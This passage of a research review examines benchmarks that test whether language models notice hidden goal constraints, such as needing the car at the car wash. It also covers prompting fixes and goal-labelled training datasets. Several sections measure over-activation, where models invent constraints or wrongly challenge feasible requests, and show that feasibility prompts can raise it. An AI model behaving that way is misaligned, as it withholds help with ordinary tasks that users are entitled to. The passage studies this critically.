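The researchers preregistered the study, freezing their analysis plan and code on 10 July 2026, before they collected the main data. They later logged five amendments. The one that matters for the results lowered the required average naturalness rating from 4 out of 5 to 3, because too few questions reached 4. The versions without a constraint read less naturally (3.3 to 3.6 on average, depending on the round) than those with one (4.0 to 4.2). Odd wording probably didn't cause many errors, though, since the irrelevant clauses made the questions about as awkward and changed no model's accuracy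 by more than 0.023.

Each of ten models answered every prompt seven times in July 2026. The models had to pick one of two options, whose order varied between scenarios. A program extracted the choice, so the main results don't depend on a judge model. The values of *p*<sub>R</sub> and *S* below follow from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for the two versions.

| Model | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* | Rank by *p*<sub>A</sub> | Rank by *S* |
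|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
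| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |

All ten models over-activate more than they under-activate, so a test with the constraint always present overstates their scores by 0.04 (DeepSeek R1) to 0.11 (GPT-5.4). When cases without the constraint are included, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, and GPT-5.4 falls below two open-weight models that missed the constraint more often.

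The models' individual ranks are weak evidence. With 100 scenarios, a selectivity of around 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is larger than the difference between most neighbours in the table. The flattery is a more robust result, because it has the same sign for every model and remains after removing 17 scenarios that the researchers had already used in a pilot.

Presence constraints were again the hardest. Averaged over the ten models, *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four families. Over-activation hardly differed (0.19 for presence, 0.21 to 0.28 elsewhere), so the low score on presence comes from missing the constraint rather than from a weaker habit of caution on those questions. When the constraint applied, GPT-5.4 got every answer right in the other four families but chose the constraint-heavy action in only 47% of its answers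 on presence. On a question about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence constraint. The comparison rests on only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues label it exploratory.

Stating the constraint explicitly helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.87 to 0.98, while adding the irrelevant clause improved neither score. This fits the view that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, although a sentence saying that the couch is too heavy to carry leaves them little to infer.

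It's less clear that over-activation is a general habit of caution. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer in all seven samples for 95% of the 400 prompts, and in the remaining 5% it was right fewer than five times. Its usual answer changed correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs and stayed on the constraint-heavy action in the other 19. A model that was always cautious would fail every pair, and one that was cautious at random would give different answers across samples. Claude Opus 4.6 makes nearly the same mistakes on particular errands each time. It may associate those errands with driving or with the longer procedure, or it may see a reason for caution that the raters didn't. Its explanations for those 19 pairs would help show which, but the forced-choice format produces few explanations.

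Contamination is a smaller worry here than with the original puzzle. A model that had learned from the internet that the answer is "drive" would have a higher *p*<sub>A</sub> but probably a lower *p*<sub>R</sub>, so its selectivity would rise less than its score on the trap questions.

There appear to be no paired results for models released since July 2026. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in CORE-100. But they used only impossible requests, so a model that refused anything peculiar would get a perfect score. A paired test would also need a feasible version of each request, such as carrying water in a ladle instead of a slotted spoon.

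### Comparing the models with people

The raters' selectivity on the 100 scenarios was 0.867. They chose the constraint-heavy action in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied and in 9.8% when it didn't. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876, but this doesn't necessarily mean the other nine are worse at this than people.

The reference is too high for that, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Suppose four of the five raters pick driving for the couch and one picks it for the lamp. That scenario just qualifies, with a human selectivity of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They dropped any scenario on which the raters did worse, so the human average couldn't have been below 0.6 even if the raters had been guessing. In the first round, only 54 of the 100 scenarios qualified.

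The raters' preferences also serve as the answer key, so the majority is always scored as correct and a model loses a mark for disagreeing with it, even for a good reason. The same 20 raters took part in all three rounds, so they saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. A fair comparison would give the finished set to people who had no part in selecting it. Their selectivity would probably be lower than 0.867, and several of the models might well match it.

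### How a judge model can invent over-activation

Paired tests are easy to spoil at the grading stage. Researchers who use a judge model often write one set of grading notes explaining what a scenario tests, then use it for both versions. To test the effect of this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 (120 from each of the four versions) under two rubrics. One rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The other also included notes shared across all versions of a scenario, which state the constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and name the action that counts as the shortcut.

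With the plain rubric, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program that read off the choices on all 480 answers. With the shared notes, it still agreed on all 360 answers to the versions in which the constraint applied. Of the 120 answers to questions without the constraint, 96 (80%) were correct, but GPT-5.4 marked 95 of those wrong. It also rejected the 24 incorrect answers, so it passed only one of the 120. The notes describe a constraint that these questions no longer contain and call the correct action a shortcut, and GPT-5.4 graded accordingly. Anyone relying on those grades would have concluded that the models almost always over-activate.

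HOB used the same form of rubric, but its notes indicated where the constraint had been removed, so the error should have affected its results much less. Agreement with human graders was still lower on those questions, which suggests that some of the problem remained.

The choice of scenario pairs and grading method can change whether a model appears to miss hidden constraints or over-activate them. In their May experiment, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested 14 models on 100 scenarios from HOB, with Qwen3-32B as the only judge. They report accuracy with the constraint minus accuracy without it, which equals over-activation minus under-activation. The difference was +0.03 for GPT-5.4, which they called balanced, and −0.19 for GPT-OSS-120B, which they put among the models that miss constraints. On CORE-100, the differences are +0.22 and +0.11, and both models mainly over-activate.

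A judge that enforces absent constraints can't explain the change in GPT-OSS-120B. Such a judge would have lowered the model's May accuracy on questions without a constraint, but the model scored higher on these in May (87%) than in July (76%). The two experiments also differ in the wording of the pairs and in whether models answered freely or picked an option, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The July figures are more reliable because the pairs are more closely matched and the answers were scored without a judge. They may still be a poor guide to free-form advice, in which a model can recommend walking and mention when driving would make sense.

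Scoring free-form advice requires a judge, and the judge needs separate instructions for questions without a constraint. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of personal advice, includes such instructions in its rubric. The judge scores how a response treats an obstacle, such as the user having no savings, from 0 (ignores it) to 3 (adapts the advice to it), and marks the item "not applicable" when the scenario contains no such obstacle. This avoids penalising a good answer for leaving out an obstacle that isn't there, but it also means the item can't measure over-activation, because a response that invents an obstacle is still marked "not applicable".

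## Prompting a model to look for the goal

The cheapest remedy for a missed constraint is an extra instruction in the prompt. Each new word that a model generates depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written, so a model that writes "the car has to be at the car wash" before making a recommendation is much more likely to recommend driving. Researchers have tried several instructions that might produce such a sentence:

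| Prompt | What the model should write before it answers |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Any intermediate reasoning |
| Listing preconditions | The conditions that must hold for the stated goal to succeed |
| Decomposing the goal | The steps or resources that the goal requires |
| STAR | The situation, the task, the action that achieves it, and the result |
| Feasibility check | A judgement on whether the task is possible at all |
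| Pragmatic theory | An interpretation of what the speaker means, following a linguistic theory summarised in the prompt |

A prompt to reason step by step doesn't specify what to reason about, so the model may write at length about the distance and never mention the car. The other prompts are more specific, but none adds a fact about the errand.

### STAR alone and inside a product

STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a technique for answering job-interview questions. Jo had built it into InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product whose system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) also contained a role, a user profile and retrieved documents. InterviewMate had once answered "drive" to the car-wash question, and Jo wanted to know which of these layers was responsible. The first study put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of six system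 prompts, with the car wash 100 metres away:

| System prompt | "Drive" out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role (an expert adviser) | 0 |
| Role and user profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, profile and simulated retrieved documents | 20 |

The difference between STAR and the profile is too large to be chance (*p* = 0.001). Longer answers alone don't explain it, since responses with only the role took nearly as long to generate as those with STAR (a median of 7.6 seconds against 7.9) and were all wrong. Jo also credits the profile with 10 percentage points and the documents with another 5, and calls both necessary for perfect reliability. But the profile added only two correct answers and the documents one, and even the total increase from 17 to 20 could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.23 on the test Jo used).

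Jo attributes the improvement to the Task line. In all 17 successes with the role and STAR, the model wrote a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, and in all three failures it wrote one about the person. This fits that explanation, but the model wrote both the task and the recommendation, so a leaning toward driving could have shaped both. Writing the Task line for the model, or leaving that step out, would be a better test. Jo didn't try a plain step-by-step prompt either, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on STAR's headings.

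The model also seemed harder to correct when it had used STAR to argue for walking. After a leading follow-up question, it changed its answer in two of the four failures with STAR, compared with 53 of 54 without it. Jo attributes this to the structured argument constraining what the model writes next. That is plausible, but there were only four failures with STAR.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the STAR test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same ten-line prompt. The model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a larger run. Jo also tested the same four steps inside InterviewMate's production prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With one user profile, the model never recommended driving in 20 trials, and with another it did so six times.

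The production prompt casts the model as a job candidate and adds rules about style, exact numbers and length, including "Lead with specifics". Jo argues that such rules make the model state its conclusion before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be driven there, and recommended driving.

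Most of the failures can't be explained by the model answering too early and then reasoning correctly, as it did in the manual test. If they could, the failed responses should still state that the car must be at the car wash. Jo also had a program search for any such statement, and it found none in the 20 responses with the first profile. With the second profile, seven responses contained the statement and six recommended driving, but only two did both. So four of the six correct recommendations didn't include the reason for driving, as far as the program could detect.

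The two prompts differ in length, role and style rules, and Jo tested no prompts in between. Deleting only "Lead with specifics" would show whether that line hurts performance. Jo also didn't ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model. The model also ran without extended thinking, in which it reasons before starting the visible answer. An early conclusion might matter less with extended thinking on.

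Still, the follow-up is good evidence that a prompt can work perfectly by itself and fail in a product. Jo therefore withdrew the first study's suggestion that its results validated InterviewMate's design. Jo also reports that the product's original "drive" answer wasn't reproducible.

### A theory of conversation in the prompt

STAR is easiest to apply when the question states the goal, as the car-wash question does, but often the listener has to infer it. In one example, Nate is on his way out when his wife points at a full garbage bag and asks whether he is leaving. She wants him to take the bag with him. The example comes from PRAGMEGA, a set of multiple-choice questions about what people mean by such remarks.

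*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, October 2025) reported that models do better on these questions when the prompt includes a summary of a linguistic theory. One summary covered the philosopher Paul Grice's account, in which listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and look for another meaning when the literal one doesn't fit. The other covered relevance theory, in which listeners favour an interpretation that tells them a lot for little mental effort. The model had to reason according to the theory and then choose an answer.

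The researchers used 520 questions on indirect requests, irony, metaphor, polite lies and remarks that break Grice's rules of conversation. For comparison, they told the models to give only an answer, to think step by step, or to follow a theory that the prompt named but didn't explain. They also invented a theory in which the physical distance between two people determines what their words mean. The scores are the proportion of correct answers:

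| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice summary | Relevance summary | Grice, name only | Invented theory, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.621 | 0.592 | 0.656 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
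| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| phi-4 | 0.781 | 0.775 | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.804 |

The Grice summary beat both ordinary prompts in all six models, and phi-4 gained the most (0.096). More reasoning alone can't explain this, because thinking step by step lowered the scores of four models. Not every academic theory helps, either. With instructions to follow X-bar theory, which concerns sentence structure, every model scored lower than when it answered directly.

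Naming a theory contributes little. Sato and colleagues report that it raised larger models' scores by around one to three percentage points, but with 520 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. Naming the invented theory also produced a higher score than naming Grice's in three of the six models. The benefit seems to come from the content of the summary, which describes how to infer what the speaker meant from a mismatch between the words and the situation.

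That content also suits the test unusually well. Sato and colleagues left out two of PRAGMEGA's seven question types because they don't directly concern non-literal meaning. In the other five, looking for a non-literal meaning helps a model and can rarely hurt it. A fairer test would add cases where the literal meaning is the intended one, such as Nate's wife just wanting to know whether he is going out. There are already signs that the summary can hurt, since it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on polite lies from 77% to 66% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 82% to 72%. The researchers ran the main experiment in March 2025, and all six models are now old.

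### Does a feasibility check only reward suspicion?

SaliTrap, the benchmark of impossible requests, has the same weakness in a stronger form. Wu and colleagues tried three corrective prompts on all 1,145 items with two models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

- A prerequisite check, in which the model first considers whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible. If they don't, it should say so and not continue.
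- A two-step verdict, in which the model judges the task feasible or infeasible in one sentence, then either explains the problem and stops or carries on.
- A warning that the question may contain a premise that can't be realised, with an instruction to read it critically.

Trap avoidance means that the model identified the problem and declined the task, and a hard failure means that it never raised the problem.

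| Prompt | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: hard failure | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided | DeepSeek V4 Pro: hard failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Prerequisite check | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Two-step verdict | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

These are large gains, but the prompts were better at getting the models to mention a problem than at getting them to stop. With the two-step verdict, GLM-5.1 almost never missed the problem entirely, but 56% of its responses were neither hard failures nor successes. In some of these, the model may have declined without a proper explanation. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rigid format sometimes produces a perfunctory verdict that has no effect on the rest of the response.

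The instructions also closely match the scoring, since two of the prompts tell the model to stop when the premise fails. They allow a model to stop at the funnel problem when it would otherwise have treated it as a school exercise. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the model more clearly what to do with an absurd request.

Li and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on CORE-100, where each question has a version with the hidden constraint and one without. They measured how far a prompt changed *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub>, the rates at which a model picks the constraint-heavy action in the two versions. The change in selectivity is the difference:

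Δ*S* = Δ*p*<sub>A</sub> − Δ*p*<sub>R</sub>

A prompt that makes a model choose "drive" more often in both versions by the same amount therefore gains nothing. Three prompts on four models gave 12 preregistered comparisons. Li and colleagues kept a fourth prompt, the counterfactual check, out of this group because it hints at the contrast under test. It instructs the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place were unavailable and to consider whether its answer would still achieve the goal. The table gives Δ*S*:

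| Model | Step by step | Listing preconditions | Decomposing the goal | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

The prompt to decompose the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, the only one of the 12 changes that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The same prompt made GPT-OSS-120B miss more constraints, although that change was not significant after the correction. Six of the 12 changes were negative.

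Some of these results support the worry about suspicion. The counterfactual check barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the constraint applied (−0.003) but raised its over-activation by 0.31. A test made up only of traps would have missed this increase. Listing preconditions had a similar but smaller effect on GPT-5.4, raising over-activation by 0.049 and *p*<sub>A</sub> by only 0.004. SaliTrap contains no feasible requests, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks GLM-5.1 would have rejected after the prerequisite check.

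But suspicion can't be the whole explanation for the conflict. If the prompts had only made models more cautious, *p*<sub>A</sub> should have risen on CORE-100 along with *p*<sub>R</sub>. For the three main prompts, *p*<sub>A</sub> changed by between −0.054 and +0.033. The four models had less room to improve, since they started with *p*<sub>A</sub> between 0.87 and 1.00, whereas the two SaliTrap models started out avoiding 13% and 26% of traps. The tasks are also very different. Without a corrective prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose correctly 99.3% of the time on CORE-100 when the constraint applied, but avoided only 14.4% of traps in SaliTrap's main evaluation.

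GPT-5.4 had room to improve on presence constraints, which it respected in only 47% of its answers. Its score over all 100 scenarios rose by 0.004 with every prompt, including the prompt to list necessary conditions. Since it made no errors in the other four families, that gain would bring the 47% to about 50%. The forced-choice format may partly explain why the list prompt didn't help more, because if a model replies with little more than the chosen option, it hasn't written the list.

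The SaliTrap results are good evidence that a prompt can make a model challenge impossible requests, but they don't establish that the prompted model can tell impossible requests from possible ones. Testing the prerequisite check on possible versions of SaliTrap's requests, such as carrying the sand in a bucket instead of a funnel, would directly measure how often the check makes the model wrongly challenge a request.

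### A gain that hides a loss

Even a benchmark with both kinds of question can mislead if it reports only one overall score. Li and colleagues tried prompting models to list preconditions on HOB, their earlier 500-prompt benchmark. The share of prompts with all ten answers correct rose from 51.2% to 57.8% for Llama 4 Scout and from 65.8% to 74.8% for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An early version of *The Model Says Walk* suggested that the scores improved because the prompt led models to write out the unstated constraint and so give themselves a hint.

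For Llama 4 Scout, the separate scores contradict this. Its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on rewrites without one. That is about 14 fewer correct answers in the first group and 42 more in the second, so the overall score rose.

The average of the two scores still rose with the prompt, from 47.7% to 57.6%, so Llama 4 Scout may have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of question even though it missed more constraints. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse, and for a trip to the car wash it's usually missing the constraint. The gain on questions without a constraint was larger than the loss on the others, but it is also less certain, because HOB's pairs are loosely matched and its grading of those questions is less reliable.

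When prompted to look for the goal, GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points on both kinds of question in HOB, but the same prompt lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the conflicting results to any one difference between the benchmarks.

Prompting can make some models state a condition they would otherwise leave out, and it can work every time on a single question. There is much less evidence that it helps them judge when the condition applies. Li and colleagues tested only one wording of each prompt, so a better one may exist. A new wording would need testing inside the full prompt of the product that will use it, on questions where the condition applies and questions where it doesn't.

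## Training data that label actions with goals

Developers can also train a model to infer goals without a special prompt. The most direct training data for this are descriptions of actions or requests, labelled with the goals behind them. By 2018, researchers were collecting such data on a large scale for models much weaker than today's.

An action alone doesn't show what its goal is, so the goal has to be labeled separately. The label may come from an onlooker, the author of a how-to article, the person who acted, or another language model, and the errors in the data depend largely on that source.

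### Asking onlookers for a motive

In *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) gathered motives for 24,716 short event phrases such as "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee". They took the phrases from stories, blogs, books and a list of idioms, and replaced names with variables like PersonX. Three crowdworkers read each phrase and said whether PersonX had caused the event willingly. If so, they completed the sentence "PersonX wants to…" with up to three reasons, avoiding words from the phrase where they could. For the coffee example, they wrote "to wake up" and "to feel more energized".

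PersonX is fictional and has no actual motive for the workers to get right or wrong. They can only write down what people usually want, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are modelling "stereotypical" intents. The workers agreed moderately on whether an intent or emotional reaction exists (Cohen's κ of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this figure doesn't measure whether they agreed on what it is.

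*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) uses the same approach to collect answers to nine kinds of question about 24,313 events, and calls each kind a relation. Relations whose names begin with "x" concern PersonX, and those whose names begin with "o" concern other people. In the examples below, those for xReact, oEffect and oWant are about the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and the other six are about "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee".

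| Relation | What the worker describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why PersonX does it | To be helpful |
| xNeed | What PersonX has to do beforehand | Put the coffee in the filter |
| xWant | What PersonX wants to do next | Add cream and sugar |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX as a result | Gets thanked |
| xReact | How PersonX feels afterwards | Good |
| xAttr | What PersonX seems to be like | Helpful, deferential |
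| oEffect | What happens to others as a result | PersonY smiles |
| oReact | How others feel afterwards | Grateful |
| oWant | What others want to do next | Return the compliment |

In ATOMIC, xIntent is the relation closest to an implicit goal, since it records why PersonX makes the coffee, which is to be helpful. xNeed is the closest to a hidden constraint, since it records what PersonX must do first, such as putting the coffee in the filter. xWant records what PersonX wants to do afterward, such as adding cream and sugar, rather than the goal behind making the coffee.

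Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each could give up to four answers. For five of the relations, including xIntent and xNeed, workers first decided whether the question applied, because some events aren't PersonX's doing and others affect nobody else. This produced 877,108 triples, or about 36 per event, each containing an event, a relation and a short answer. When other workers checked a sample, they accepted 86.2% of the answers overall and 91.4% of the intents.

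An accepted answer is one that another worker found plausible, which is a fairly weak test. Someone who makes a colleague's coffee may want to be helpful, but a barista does it for wages, and a phrase with no setting doesn't show which case applies. Some answers also assume an American way of life. One ATOMIC entry says PersonX needs to dial 911 to call the police, which is the wrong number in much of the world. Another says PersonX has to drive to get to the store. Checkers with the same habits as the original workers would probably accept both answers. A model that learned to assume people drive might correctly recommend driving to the car wash, but it would also recommend driving to the corner shop.

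### Learning to complete a triple

To train a model on these triples, researchers give it the event and the relation and have it produce the answer. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, fine-tuned OpenAI's original GPT model in this way. Given "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, it should produce "to buy clothes". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ log P(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>)

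where *x*<sub>t</sub> is a word of the answer and *x*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it, including the event and the relation. The sum covers only the words of the answer, so the model learns to predict goals from events and spends no effort on predicting the events themselves.

Sap and colleagues had already trained earlier kinds of neural network on ATOMIC. They tested these networks on 100 events outside the training data, asking for ten answers per relation, and five workers marked the answers that made sense. The workers accepted 61.3% of the best model's intents, compared with 91.4% of those that people had written. The comparison favors people, because the model had to produce ten answers for every event while people could stop when they ran out of ideas. The number of answers made a large difference for COMET. Workers accepted 68.3% of its intents when it gave ten and 89.6% when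 it gave only its best one, which is within two points of the human answers.

Most of COMET's advantage came from pretraining, before it was trained on any goal labels. Bosselut and colleagues also trained the same network on the same triples from random weights. Workers accepted 58.9% of the intents it generated (again with ten answers per event), compared with 61.3% for the older model. The pretrained model also did nearly as well with a fraction of the labels. With a tenth of the training triples, it scored 12.7 on BLEU-2, a measure of how much its wording overlaps with the workers' answers. With all the triples, it scored 14.3, and the network without pretraining scored 13.2.

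In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with a larger collection of 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. No event or object in the test set appeared in the training set. Raters accepted 84.5% of the answers from a fine-tuned BART model with about 400 million weights, compared with 73.0% from GPT-3, which was over 400 times larger but had only a few examples in its prompt. Since the fine-tuned model did well on events it had seen no labels for, Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training may teach a model an "interface" to knowledge it already has, more than the knowledge itself.

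This would make goal labels a promising remedy for the car-wash failure, in which models usually have the relevant fact but don't use it. But COMET's input includes the relation, which amounts to a question. When the model receives xNeed, it has to name a precondition. A person who asks whether to walk or drive gives no such signal, and nothing in COMET's training teaches a model to look for preconditions nobody has asked about.

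One of the new relations, HinderedBy, is even closer to a hidden constraint because it records what could prevent an event, such as an allergy that stops someone from adopting a cat. Raters accepted 85% of the fine-tuned BART model's answers for this relation and only 1.3% of those from GPT-2 XL, an older model without fine-tuning. A score that low suggests that GPT-2 XL misinterpreted the prompt, so the difference is a poor measure of either model's knowledge of hindrances. The labels also record only possible hindrances, not whether they are present in a given case. A model trained only on these labels might warn every prospective cat owner about allergies, which would be over-activation.

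### How-to articles, shoppers and language models

The title of a how-to article states its goal. In *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020) collected 112,505 wikiHow articles and treated each title as a goal and each paragraph heading as a step towards it. They turned these into multiple-choice questions, such as whether the goal of the step "choose a color of lipstick" is to get pink lips, read lips, lip-sync or draw lips.

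A model can sometimes answer such questions without reading the step, because the right answer differs superficially from the wrong ones. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues picked one of the four options at random, made it the correct answer and replaced the question with one that fitted it. A model that sees only the options can then do no better than chance. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, chose the right goal 82.0% of the time after fine-tuning on 185,231 questions. Two of the researchers scored 98.0%, but the test included only questions where all three crowdworkers had agreed with the label, so it was bound to be easy for people.

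The training also helped the model classify requests to voice assistants. Without seeing any examples from the Snips dataset, it assigned 78% of the requests to the right one of seven categories, compared with about 14% for guessing. This transfer is impressive, but people usually tell a voice assistant what they want, so the task may require little inference about implicit goals. Some of the gain may also come from practice at multiple-choice questions. Training RoBERTa on the same number of multiple-choice questions unrelated to goals would have shown how much.

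wikiHow's labels are reliable in the sense that the author really did write the steps to achieve the goal. They are less reliable as a guide to why people act. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who asks a voice assistant where to buy a yoga mat probably wants to do yoga, but people also buy yoga mats to sleep on when camping. How-to authors also omit what they think their readers know, such as the need to bring a car to a car wash.

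The person who took an action is the obvious one to ask about its goal. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks. After certain kinds of action, the extension had an 8% chance of opening a window for the shopper to explain what they had just done. Shoppers therefore explained their own actions soon after taking them, but they gave only 604 reasons for 28,904 recorded actions, or about 2%. Asking more often would produce more labels but would also interrupt the shopping more and might change it. Shoppers can also misreport their reasons, especially for a click they barely thought about.

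Because the data had so few reasons, *Customer-R1* (2025) used a language model to write the missing ones. Its cleaned version of the same data had 207 reasons for 5,856 actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the web page, the shopper's action and some real examples, and generated a "plausible" reason. If it filled every gap, it wrote about 96% of the reasons, so most of the labels are again an observer's guesses. Because Claude was given the action, it could generate a reason even for an accidental click.

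*Recon* (2026) tests model-written explanations more strictly. It generates several for a user's action and keeps those that best predict the user's behaviour. This should remove many explanations that merely sound good, but it can't guarantee the right one. A shopper who always picks the cheapest product may be short of money or may just dislike waste, and both explanations predict the same purchases.

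Language models can also write the whole dataset. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 invent 165,000 events and complete seven of ATOMIC's relations for each. This produced about 6.5 million triples for an estimated $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for 600,000 human-written ones. Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples and 86.8% of the human ones. The researchers then trained a small classifier on human judgements to reject bad triples. After it discarded about 60% of GPT-3's triples, raters accepted 96.4% of the rest. A GPT-2 XL model trained on the remaining triples did better than one trained on the human-written set (87.5% against 81.5%).

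West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) lowered the cost further in *NovaCOMET*, spending about $400 on 2.2 million entries written mostly by GPT-3.5. They replaced the fixed relations with ordinary questions such as "What is the prerequisite for this situation?" They noticed that the model seemed to produce physical common sense less naturally than other kinds. This is a drawback for teaching hidden constraints, since knowing that a car has to be at the car wash is physical common sense.

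Acceptance rates for machine-written labels need careful interpretation because raters accept what seems normal to them. A classifier trained on their judgements will tend to keep typical motives and may discard unusual ones that are true of some people. West and colleagues found that the triples were more varied in wording after filtering, but differently worded triples can express the same motive.

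High acceptance also doesn't ensure that the labels are better for training. *CAR* (2023) trained question-answering models on GPT-3's triples alone, filtered at several levels of strictness, and these models did not outperform models trained on the original ATOMIC. In *CANDLE* (2024), however, the baseline model pretrained on GPT-3's triples had the highest expert acceptance of all the baselines. The results may conflict because CANDLE tested models on completing triples, the same form as the training data, while CAR tested them on answering questions.

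### Fine-tuning recent models on goal labels

In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) give models screenshots and actions recorded while someone used a website or phone. The models have to describe in a sentence what the person was trying to do. The recordings come from datasets meant for training software agents, in which people carried out assigned tasks. Cohen and colleagues reverse the direction of that training, using the actions as the input and the task as the label.

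These labels have a firmer basis than ATOMIC's because someone wrote down a real goal for each recording in advance, but the recorded behaviour is tidier than normal. *FC-MIR* (2025) observes that recordings in an earlier dataset for predicting intent mostly show someone completing a single task, while real use contains many redundant or ineffective actions. Cohen and colleagues add that their data are mostly in English and centred on the United States, and that real users switch between applications and change their minds.

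People can't always recover the assigned goal either. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), human observers watched such recordings, and their descriptions fully matched the assigned task for 80% of website recordings and 76% of phone recordings. On the phone recordings, two observers' descriptions matched each other 94% of the time. They often agreed on a description that left out or changed part of the assigned goal. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, which is a problem for datasets like Event2Mind and ATOMIC, where agreement and plausibility are the only checks.

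Sometimes a recording of someone's actions doesn't show their goal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a person whose task is to delete all emails from a certain sender, when there are none. No observer could tell from the recording that the person meant to delete anything. If developers train a model to label the recording with that task, they teach it to add details it has no evidence for.

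To avoid this, the researchers used one model to summarise each screen and action, and a second to infer the goal from the summaries. Before fine-tuning the second model, they used a large language model to strip the labels of any detail that the summaries didn't support. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B on the website recordings. Precision is the share of facts in the model's description that belong to the true goal, recall is the share of facts in the true goal that the model included, and F1 combines them.

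| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording, step-by-step prompt | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.647 |
| Full recording, fine-tuned | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.671 |
| Summaries, no fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.802 |
| Summaries, fine-tuned on uncleaned labels | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.773 |
| Summaries, fine-tuned on cleaned labels | 0.752 | 0.814 | 0.746 |

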